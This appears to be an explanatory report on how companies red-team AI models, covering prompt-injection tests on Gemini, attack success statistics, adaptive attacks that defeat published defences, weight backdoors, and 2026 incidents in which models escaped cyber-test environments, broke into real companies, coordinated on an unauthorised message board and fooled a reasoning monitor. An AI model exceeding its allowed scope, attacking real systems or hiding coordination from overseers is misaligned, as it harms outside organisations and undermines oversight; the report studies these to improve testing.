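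Google also used the attacks to train Gemini 2.5. It used another method to turn the successful attack texts into many thousands of variations, and trained the model to carry out the user's request while ignoring the hidden instruction. The training examples included the email function but not the calendar function, so the testers could see whether the resistance carried over to an unfamiliar tool. They then developed new attacks against the trained model.

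| Scenario and attack | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that the average attack success rate fell by about 47%. Their table shows that this is a drop in percentage points, from about 89% to 42%. The average understates the remaining danger because an attacker can choose the method that works best, and in the calendar scenario that method still succeeded almost every time. The researchers think this may be partly because Gemini 2.5 is more capable, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better.

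On a set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% for that model to 18% for Gemini 2.5. A company that tested only with a fixed list of past attacks would have overestimated the improvement.

Adding a warning not to reveal private information reduced TAP's success in the calendar scenario to 6.2%. The same warning had reduced it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so in this scenario the warning contributed much more than the training. But the warning is difficult to use in a real product because users sometimes want an assistant to share private information, for example to give an airline their passport number.

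The figures are for the Flash versions of two Gemini models from early 2025, tested without the protections that Google adds to its products. They do not measure how often an attack would have succeeded against an ordinary Gemini user, or how well later models resist such attacks.

### Marking one's own work

A company that tests its own product can be criticised for marking its own work, because the testers have the same employer as the people who want to launch the product, and that employer decides which results to publish. Feffer and colleagues accept that red teaming behind closed doors can be effective, but argue that treating it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A critic quoted in Fortune's *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (2025) said that a small team at Microsoft or anywhere else will always overlook some use of AI, which would be true even if the team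 were completely impartial.

Microsoft now accepts part of this criticism. Its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, published in July 2026, acknowledged that no internal team has all the specialist, linguistic and regional knowledge needed to find the most serious faults. Microsoft announced an External Red Team Alliance, which gives money to 18 university laboratories and includes a network of specialists who can take part in the company's tests. NYU (2026) said that one of its research groups had received $25,000. The gifts are unrestricted, so Microsoft does not set the research questions or require particular results, but they do not by themselves give a university the right to test unreleased products.

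Microsoft also pays for or arranges more direct outside testing. In the year covered by its 2026 report, it worked with ten firms on general AI risks and with eight firms and government institutes on dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) says that testing for national security risks must involve governments because they have expertise that companies lack.

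Insiders have access that outsiders lack, which is the usual argument for in-house testing. Microsoft's staff could try MAI-Image-1 without its filters, and Google's could see the probabilities behind Gemini's answers. Google's results weaken this argument for at least one kind of attack. TAP, the most successful method overall, used only the model's visible output, so a capable outsider could have run it too. Access mattered more for fixing the model, since only Google could use the successful attacks to retrain Gemini.

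A fault in Microsoft's Copilot also shows how outside researchers and the company can contribute different things. The researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to access files without leaving the usual entry in the audit log, which records who has opened which files. Microsoft then searched more than 90 million other security records, which the researchers could not have done, and fixed the log. It reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the fault or harmed a customer, but outsiders cannot check that conclusion.

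In-house testers are not necessarily lenient. Shi and colleagues published a 94.6% attack success rate against their own company's model and explained why a more flattering test was misleading. None of this evidence compares internal and external teams on the same product, so it cannot show which find more faults. The case for independence is stronger for decisions about whether a fault should delay a release and whether to tell the public, because the company's commercial interest is most direct there.

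### Amazon, Microsoft and Google compared

The table below is based on the companies' own accounts. Only Amazon's description of its AI-research tests has some outside support, from METR. For Google, the table covers only the automated attacks on Gemini.

| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from the product team | Testing group apparently within the organisation that develops Nova; outside firms for some tests | Central AI Red Team; product teams also test their own work | Google DeepMind tests models that it develops |
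| When testing happens | During training, before release and before significant updates | Before and after release | Continuously, on past, current and future versions |
| Human or automated | Both | Both, with PyRIT for automated attacks | Mainly automated, after early attacks by hand |
| Power to delay a release | Senior leadership decides after reviewing the results | Assessment teams review results before release; the account of these reviews mentions no red-team veto | No separate power described; Shi and colleagues did not influence the final choice of model beyond the normal process |
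| What the company publishes | Evaluations of some models, with benchmark scores but few red-team figures | Number of operations, case studies and tools, but few success rates | Attack methods, success rates and defences that failed |

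## How a test is run and what its numbers mean

Suppose a company tests whether its coding assistant will help someone write a program that steals passwords, and its testers report that 5% of their attacks succeeded. The meaning of that figure depends on choices the testers made before they counted the results.

### From the choice of harm to the report

The testers first decide what counts as a success. "The assistant helps with malware" is too vague, because it could cover a general explanation of how such programs work or a fragment of code that does not run. They might instead count only complete code that collects saved passwords and sends them to another computer. They also choose an attacker to imitate, for example someone with an ordinary paid account, little programming experience and a weekend to spare. The test then excludes an attack that takes a specialist a month, even if it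 works.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, recommend writing these choices down as a threat model that states the criterion for success, the range of harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The researchers, all from Microsoft, show how a poor choice of requests can spoil a test. They looked at 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. One request, listed under adult content, asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that only one of the ten requests about politics would clearly break OpenAI's rules if a model answered it, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model can score badly on such a list without producing anything dangerous.

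Next, the testers settle their access and the rules. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can see inside the model, attackers who see the probabilities behind its output, and attackers who see only the output. The person with the paid account sees only the output. The rules state which accounts and systems the testers may attack, how they store harmful material and when they must stop. If the assistant can run code, the rules must also cover the computers it can reach.

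Testers write some attacks by hand, using role play, disguised wording or a gradual approach over several turns. Software can generate many more, usually by refining the most promising prompts, as in Google's attacks on Gemini.

Amazon tested the Nova 2 models during training with software from Chatterbox Labs that worked in a similar way. According to *Testing GenAI models alongside model builds*, by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, the software started from a fixed set of hostile prompts so that the testers could compare models. It then changed each prompt step by step until the model gave a harmful answer or the software ran out of changes. The paper claims that this "guaranteed" that a better score meant better resistance in the real world. That claim is too strong, because an attacker can try changes that the software does not contain.

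When running the attacks, the testers fix the model's settings, including its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. They send each prompt several times and save every answer. Detailed records matter because other researchers may later want to recalculate the results. Chouldechova and colleagues could not do this with the data others had logged, so they had to run new experiments for their paper.

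Someone then has to decide which answers meet the criterion. People can read a few hundred answers, but for many thousands the testers usually use another model as a judge and check its decisions against a sample that people have labelled.

Many successful attacks exploit the same fault. Suppose the judge flags 30 answers, and 20 of them come from one role play with the names changed. The engineers need to hear about that role play only once, so the testers group the 20 answers into a single finding. They should still count all 20 in the success rate, because removing repeated successes but keeping repeated failures would make the model look safer than it is.

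The report describes each finding in enough detail for the engineers to reproduce it, and usually rates its severity. It should also give what counted as a successful attack, the attacker's access, the model's settings, the number of tries per request and the judge's error rates. Without these, nobody can compare the results with those of another test.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. If the testers of the coding assistant send each of 60 requests ten times, and 30 of the 600 attempts succeed, the rate is 5%. These figures and the others for the coding assistant below are illustrative.

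Suppose testers try 60 requests ten times each, and 30 of the 600 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 5%. Many researchers instead count a request as a success if any of its tries worked. The rate is then 50% if the 30 successes came from 30 different requests, but only 5% if three requests worked all ten times.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, an older Meta model. One method appeared to succeed 89% of the time and the other 31%, but the first result was based on choosing from 392 answers to each request, and the second on a single answer. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries.

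If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 0.5% chance per try, the chance of at least one success is about 39% in 100 tries (1 − 0.995^100) and above 99% in 1,000. A program can send 1,000 prompts cheaply, so a model may have little protection against a persistent attacker even when the success rate in a report looks negligible.

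A test with no successes also leaves the true success rate uncertain. If 1,000 independent tries all fail, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, since at that rate 1,000 failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. Statisticians call 0.3% the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made another 1,000 tries would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Repeated attempts at the same request tend to succeed or fail together because they share its subject and wording, so they are not independent. Suppose one request in a set of 100 works half the time and the other 99 never work, which gives an average success rate of 0.5%. Someone who picks a request at random and tries it 100 times has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, far below the 39% given by the formula that assumes independence. Someone who knows which request works will probably succeed within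 a few tries. Later attempts also become more likely to work as attackers learn from refusals, but less likely if the company suspends accounts after repeated refusals.

Chouldechova and colleagues showed how much the spread across requests matters. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 settings, and collected 49 answers to each request in every setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But when they counted a request as successful if any of its 49 answers was harmful, the rate rose with the temperature. More randomness made many requests less likely to work on a single try, but it gave a small chance to others that had almost never worked, and 49 tries were often enough to get a harmful answer from those.

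### What automated judges get wrong

A judge can miss harmful answers and flag harmless ones. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it correctly lets pass. Suppose the judge in the coding-assistant test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and it flags 5% of the answers. If the true share of harmful answers is a, then

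0.05 = 0.90a + 0.02(1 − a)

and a is 0.03/0.88, or about 3.4%. Of the 600 answers, about 20 were really harmful. The judge caught 18 of them, missed two and raised 12 false alarms. The testers can remove the false alarms by reading the 30 flagged answers. To find the two that the judge missed, they would have to search the other 570.

The same judge would flag about 2% of answers as harmful even if the model never gave a harmful one. Reported rates of 1% or 2% can therefore consist largely of the judge's mistakes.

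This problem does not show up in a judge's overall accuracy. Dupuy and colleagues kept the judge in Amazon's Nova 2 tests above 95% accuracy, but if 5% of answers are harmful, a judge that labels every answer harmless is also right 95% of the time. They do not give the judge's sensitivity or specificity, so readers cannot tell how much its mistakes changed the measured success rates.

Comparing models is also difficult because a judge may make different mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two models both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are 60% for the first model and 46% for the second, because the judge raises more false alarms on the first and misses more harmful answers from the second.

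Researchers noticed that two automated judges often marked a safe type of answer from Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models. The method of attack can also mislead a judge. Some jailbreaks add a string of meaningless characters to the request, which may make the model produce confused text that the judge mistakes for real help. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to measure the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack method.

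### More tries, adaptive programs and skilled people

Repeating a request may work nearly as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft sent the 160 requests from the earlier comparison to the smallest Llama 2 chat model without disguising them, trying each one 50 times at a high temperature. They found that 83% of the requests worked at least once, compared with 31% on the first try in the earlier comparison. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that comparison had reached 88%.

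The jump from 31% to 83% can't be attributed to extra tries alone, because the two teams used different judges and settings, and many of the requests were barely harmful. The result is still a useful baseline. If a new jailbreak gets 50 tries, its inventors should show that it beats 50 plain repetitions. The result also shows why the simple formula fails. If each try had an independent 31% chance of success, practically every request would have worked within 50 tries, but 17% did not.

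A more serious problem for companies is that a fixed set of attacks contains only what worked in the past, while a real attacker looks for something the defence does not cover. Google's tests of Gemini showed part of this gap, since old attacks were much less effective against the newer model than fresh attacks were.

Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They chose or adjusted an attack for each defence, gave it plenty of computing power and checked the successful attacks by hand. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

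Two of the defences tested were meant to stop prompt injection. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A standard set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but an automated search that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time.

Another defence, RPO, adds optimised text to the prompt to prevent jailbreaks. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), which describes an automated system that combines attacks, also includes tests of RPO.

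| Attack on RPO | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR, in which one model rewrites prompts to attack another | 7% | *AutoRedTeamer* |
| ArtPrompt, which disguises words as pictures made of characters | 12% | *AutoRedTeamer* |
| AutoRedTeamer's combined attacks | 39% | *AutoRedTeamer* |
| Search guided by the model's internal calculations | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| A model trained by trial and error to write attacks | 98% | Nasr and colleagues |

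Differences between the two sets of tests may explain part of the gap between 39% and 96%. But even the first three figures would lead to different decisions. A company that had tried only PAIR might have concluded that RPO stopped 93% of attacks.

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. Participants succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. These counts do not show how often a typical participant succeeded. The researchers deliberately ignored cost because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break a defence at all, so their results do not show how many real attackers could afford to. Google DeepMind's cheap attacks on Gemini suggest that many could, at least for prompt injection.

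### When models left the test environment

Testing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks is riskier than testing what it will write, because the testers instruct it to break into computers. They often switch off the safeguards that customers get and rely on isolating the test computers from the rest of the internet. In 2026, that isolation failed in tests of models from Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI, and the models broke into real organisations' systems.

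Models from all four companies did this in tests run by Irregular, an Israeli firm that evaluates models before release. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that in one test the firm told models to break into a fictional company. Its engineers usually check that the names of fictional companies are not in use, but this time they missed a little-known real website with the same name. The test environment also had internet access by mistake, so in a few runs the models attacked the real site.

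Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar accident in July. It found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems downloaded and ran. In the sixth, an internal research model broke into a third company and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had not noticed anything.

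Anthropic's search had missed some runs. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and reported finding no others of similar or worse severity.

Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, there is still a 63% chance of at least one accident in 10,000 independent runs. Irregular usually runs thousands of simulations before a release, often in only 48 to 72 hours. The accidents are also hard to spot, because the logs are full of attacks that the testers asked for. At the same accident rate, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of normal runs would raise about 100 false alarms for every real accident.

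Meta's case was similar. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*, citing Reuters, reported that a misconfigured test gave one of Meta's models internet access and that the model exploited a flaw in an outside service. Google's cases dated from May but became public only in September, when Google confirmed them to the Wall Street Journal. According to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Irregular said it had notified the relevant AI companies in late July.

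Gemini entered the systems of three companies. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google said that the model stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real, and Google did not regard the model's behaviour as misalignment. Three stops are weak evidence that the model stops reliably. If the runs were independent, a model that stopped only 37% of the time would still have a 5% chance of stopping in all three.

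Anthropic's researchers replayed the run in which the internal model had stopped its attack, starting from various earlier points. The model usually carried on with the attack, and Anthropic concluded that the original outcome might have been lucky.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of the accidents. It first described them mainly as operational failures, because the prompts told Claude that it had no internet access and Claude wrote in its reasoning that the systems it found were simulated. Later replays cast doubt on this. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Irregular had argued that its incident showed nothing notable about any particular model. The replays better support Anthropic's revised explanation, which is that isolation would have prevented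 the break-ins, but a model's behavior once online depended partly on the model.

OpenAI's most serious accident happened in its own tests, without Irregular. In July, OpenAI models broke out of an internal cyber evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, where they looked for answers to their tasks. METR (2026), which investigated the incident with the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had meant to isolate them, so their results could no longer count as independent attempts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

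OpenAI had a chance to notice earlier. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

*Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that many security specialists would see Anthropic's mistakes as "sloppy". He noted that security firms routinely test dangerous software in isolated environments, and that people expect them to check that the isolation works. The comparison is fair for the Irregular cases, where the models used an open connection that ordinary checks could have found. It fits the Hugging Face case less well, because OpenAI's models got out through previously unknown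 flaws.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and added a monitor that can block an attempt to leave the test environment, end the run and alert a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also sets out what it now asks of outside firms that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

- They keep the test environment off the internet by default and verify this before every evaluation.
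- They first have the model try to escape, under close supervision, so that they can find weaknesses.
- They confirm that each task has a solution, because models that cannot finish a task tend to look for other ways to do it.
- They tell the model what it may and may not attack.
- They monitor every run as it happens and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

Anthropic wants testers to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second statement may be false, as it was in the Irregular tests, and a model that then finds a connection may treat whatever it reaches as part of the simulation.

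Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably caught behaviour like that in the accidents. But a separate monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. Automated judges of ordinary jailbreak tests could be fooled in the same way.

OpenAI said it was isolating its test environments more strictly, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring. It also began reviewing how it works with outside testers, including when they may have internet access and when they must stop a run (OpenAI (2026)). Irregular promised to recheck fictional names before each run, review more of the models' actions by hand and agree more clearly with its customers on how each test is set up. Google said it had worked with its testing partner on changes to the process but gave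 no details.

Outsiders still do not know how many incidents there were in total. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reported that security experts criticised Irregular for leaving the number out of its account.

The companies and their testers also have not settled how much internet access a realistic test needs. Irregular argues that some access is necessary because real attackers use the internet, and a test without it may underestimate a model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests AI models, deliberately allowed access in an evaluation that began on 25 July. Its instructions listed the networks the models could attack but did not explain how they could use the open internet. OpenAI reported that the institute identified 19 events in which models exceeded the test's scope, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The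 institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour.

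## What is checked before an outside model goes live on a cloud platform

Amazon's senior leaders can hold back a Nova model until they are satisfied with its safeguards. Amazon's safety framework does not cover models from Anthropic or DeepSeek, and its leaders can't hold back their release. Amazon decides only whether to host those models on Bedrock, and on what terms.

Several groups may test an outside model before it reaches users of a finished product, and they differ in what they can stop.

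| Who tests | What they can test | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The bare model and its safeguards | The release everywhere, until it publishes the weights |
| Government institutes | Capabilities and safeguards, if they have access | Nothing under the voluntary US scheme, though governments have other legal powers |
| Early-access partners | The model in their own work, such as finding flaws in software | Nothing, but they can warn the developer |
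| Host | The model's files, its behaviour and the platform's filters | The model's listing on that platform |
| Deployer | The finished product | That product |

Refusing to host a model has a limited effect on whether customers can use it. If Microsoft had turned down DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, its customers could still have downloaded the weights and run the model themselves. Customers can often buy access to a closed model from its developer or another cloud company.

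### Licences and file scans

A host first needs the right to offer the model. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell copies, so hosts did not need a contract with the company. Hosts do need a contract with the developer to offer a closed model. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud division that runs Bedrock, links to the licence terms in each closed model's model card, such as *Claude Fable 5*.

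The next check is for malware in the model's files. An attacker can hide a program there that runs as soon as someone loads the model and could steal data from the host's computers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats such a program as ordinary malware, which standard scanning tools can look for. Microsoft scans "high-visibility" models in Foundry, its platform for AI models, and does so before release, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*. Foundry's catalogue already held more than 1,800 models in January 2025, and a little-known one may not qualify for the scan.

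According to Hiep Dang, a vice president at the security firm HiddenLayer, his company's scanner checks open models before they join Microsoft's curated collection. It looks for malicious code, known and unknown security flaws, and signs of a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger later. HiddenLayer has an interest in presenting its scanner as thorough.

Backdoors are the hardest of these to find because they can be in the model's weights. For example, an attacker might train a coding model to add a security flaw whenever a certain company's name appears in the request. The files would contain no malicious program, only weights that look much like any other model's. Microsoft describes this kind of tampering as a subtler problem than malware.

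A file scan also cannot show how easily users can jailbreak the model. To learn that, the host has to run the model and attack it.

### DeepSeek-R1 on Azure and Bedrock

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with strong reasoning abilities and weights that were free to download. Microsoft added it to its catalogue within days. Microsoft wrote in *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* that the model had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations", including automated assessments of its behaviour and extensive security reviews.

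Microsoft's announcement gave no test results, such as an attack success rate, and did not list the harms tested for. Foley (2025), in *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub*, quotes company officials describing the red teaming as automated. That would fit the short time available, because software can send a model thousands of hostile prompts in a few days, but specialists in fields such as biological weapons would struggle to plan and complete a careful study so quickly.

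In May 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate hearing that the company had been able to analyse R1 and "change the code in the model" to remove harmful side effects, as Entrepreneur's *Microsoft Employees Are Banned From Using This Popular AI App* reports. He also said that Microsoft did not let its employees use DeepSeek's own app, partly because the app stores data in China. Dataconomy's *Brad Smith testifies Microsoft blocked DeepSeek app for employees* (2025) notes that he gave no details of the changes to the model.

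Smith may have meant further training or changes to the software around the model. The difference matters to customers because, if Microsoft retrained R1, outside tests of DeepSeek's original release might not apply to the version on Azure.

Amazon offered R1 from 30 January, at first through a marketplace and a service for importing models into Bedrock. In March it added a version that AWS runs for its customers. In *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS advised customers to check the model's output for bias and monitor the results. It also "strongly" recommended Bedrock's evaluation tools and Guardrails, a set of content filters. It did not mention a safety test of its own.

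On Azure, Microsoft turned its content filter on by default and let customers opt out. Customers using the managed version in Amazon's Bedrock had to set up its filters, called Guardrails, themselves.

Amazon's rule for the earlier marketplace version is less clear. AWS wrote that customers could use the model "only" with ApplyGuardrail, a Guardrails function. The Stack took this to mean that filtering was mandatory, but AWS may have meant only that the other ways of connecting Guardrails did not work with that version. The Stack also reported that Google Cloud had made R1 available on Vertex, its AI platform, with less publicity.

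DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, and Microsoft added the new version, R1-0528, in early June. In *DeepSeek-R1-0528 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*, Moneypenny (2025) wrote that the new version had been through Azure's safety evaluations. She also warned customers that researchers had found it weaker than other models on safety and jailbreak benchmarks, though about as good as the original R1. She suggested that customers keep the content filter and run independent evaluations. Microsoft listed the model despite knowing of this weakness, so its evaluations were not a simple pass-or-fail test.

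### Government tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, provided outside figures. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* appeared on 30 September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek's R1 reached the cloud platforms. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

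CAISI also tested agents built on the models by planting instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents using leading American models. In the simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. NIST's summary gives the ratio but not the rates behind it, so the size of the risk is hard to judge, since 12% against 1% would be a much smaller problem than 96% against 8%.

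The evaluation had a political purpose. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI had to examine Chinese models, and the commerce secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The finding on jailbreaks is still credible, because Microsoft had warned its customers of the same weakness in June, even though it had a commercial reason to play the weakness down. NIST called R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, so the original R1 is unlikely to have done better.

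A host's filter would need to block about 91% of the harmful answers to cut their rate from 94% to 8% (1 − 8/94). NIST did not state whether any cloud company's filter was on during the tests, so the 94% rate may be much higher than users of a filtered product would have seen. That rate is a better guide for customers who opted out of the filter or never set one up.

A government evaluation does not always cover safeguards. In late 2025, CAISI examined Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It measured the model's abilities in areas such as programming and hacking, and how often the model repeated Communist Party talking points, but it reported no jailbreak test. The results would have given a host little help in deciding which filters to put around the model.

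The next assessment of a Kimi model was more useful and came sooner. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, so a host could have read it before the weights were due. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking simulated networks or trying to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

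K3 was less capable than the leading American models. The testers gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It did not manage to run code of its choice, the most serious result, with any of them, while the most capable models did so with 20 on average. In a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

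K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and defenders on a real network might detect the attacker long before the last step.

The testers' comparison shows that anyone offering K3 would need other protections to stop this kind of misuse. It does not show whose safeguards were better, because the testers had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do.

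Sometimes the assessment comes too late to inform a host's first decision about whether to offer a model. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the company had released the weights. It described the model's safeguards as mixed and found that they, too, allowed help with developing exploits. Waiting for this result would have put a host about three weeks behind competitors that offered the model at release.

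### Testing Claude Fable 5 before its release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small number of trusted organisations. Because Anthropic keeps the weights private, it could decide who tested the model before launch and which version they received.

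Anthropic reports in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and its own teams attacked Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. They spent thousands of hours in total and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic also says the tests showed that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model.

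Anthropic does not say how the hours were split between its own staff and outsiders, or what access each group had. The total is also smaller than it may sound. A team of 25 people working full time would put in 4,000 hours in four weeks. If 10,000 users each spent an hour trying to jailbreak the model on a single day after its release, they would put in 10,000 hours.

Anthropic published these claims on 12 June, while it was disputing a government order against the model, so it had a strong reason to stress how thorough the testing had been. But it also admitted that it expected testers and users to keep finding narrow jailbreaks, and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. Thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak are good evidence that one was hard to find, but much weaker evidence about narrow jailbreaks.

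Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that CAISI researchers tested both the original safeguards and a later version and agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The wording is Anthropic's, and the company gives no success rate from CAISI's tests.

### Amazon's early access through Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing gave Amazon a way to examine Anthropic's strongest models before most customers could. The Anthropic programme gives selected partners access for defensive work, such as finding flaws in their own software. AWS was a partner when the programme began in April 2026, according to the Observer. Its staff probably had about two months with Claude Mythos Preview before Fable 5, a later model of the same class, came out.

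Amazon could learn from this experience how well a Mythos model finds and exploits software flaws. The experience was less useful for judging Fable 5 as customers would receive it, because that product depends heavily on classifiers that block cyber requests. Anthropic does not say whether Amazon also had access to Fable 5 and its classifiers before the launch.

AWS likewise made Fable 5 available to all customers and restricted Mythos 5 to those who already had access to Mythos Preview, according to its launch notice (AWS, 2026).

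### Fable 5 on Bedrock from the first day

Fable 5 was available on Bedrock the day Anthropic released it. In its launch post, AWS attributed the main claims about the model's abilities to Anthropic and described its safeguards. If a request looked harmful in areas such as cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead. AWS gave accounts access gradually, so some had to wait.

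There is no record of a cloud host testing Fable 5 before launch in AWS's announcements or Anthropic's accounts of the testing. Amazon may still have tested the model, either as one of the private participants that Anthropic did not name or separately without announcing it. By 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government had received a report by Amazon researchers on a jailbreak, so Amazon had people who could do this work.

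AWS published the conditions for using the model. Before sending a first request, customers had to agree that Bedrock could share their data with Anthropic. Anthropic required the platform to keep all prompts and answers for 30 days and to allow people to review them. AWS warned that this data would leave its security boundary. In 2023, Amazon had said it did not store Bedrock customers' prompts and answers or pass them on. It gave up that promise, which many companies value, for this model.

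Anthropic wanted the data because some misuse is visible only over many exchanges. One question about a program's memory errors looks like ordinary debugging, but 200 such questions about a hospital's software may be preparation for an attack. This monitoring starts only when customers use the model, so it can't replace testing before release, but it can limit the damage from a jailbreak that testers missed.

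AWS (2026) made Fable 5.1 generally available on 1 September and took over part of this work for the model. It now keeps prompts and answers within its own boundary for human safety review, so customers no longer have to share them with Anthropic. Some eligible customers can use the model without any data being retained, at least until the end of 2026. Under this arrangement, Amazon's staff learn directly how people try to misuse an outside model on Bedrock, and they could use that knowledge to design tests for the next one.

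### Amazon's position in late 2026

In its public statements, Amazon supports rigorous testing but does not say who should do it. In mid-September, shortly after several AI companies called for slower or more cautious development, an Amazon spokesperson told Reuters that companies should release models when they are ready and safe to use, which takes rigorous tests and solid safeguards. Bensinger reports in *Amazon pide salvaguardas y pruebas rigurosas antes de lanzar modelos de IA* that Amazon did not call for a slowdown or say whether it would adopt measures like those the other companies had agreed on. The reported remarks do not distinguish between models Amazon trains and models it sells for others.

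Fable 5.2 became available on Bedrock on 9 November. Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model but is less restricted. Anthropic controls access to it through its own verification programmes, even when customers buy it through AWS.

Asked that month how Amazon tests its own systems and responds to threats, Stephen Schmidt, the company's chief security officer, told the Observer, "We look at each major model and release in depth". He went on to say that Amazon matches its tasks to the most effective and efficient model. He was not describing a safety check before a model joins Bedrock, where Amazon can sell customers a model that is a poor choice for its own security staff.

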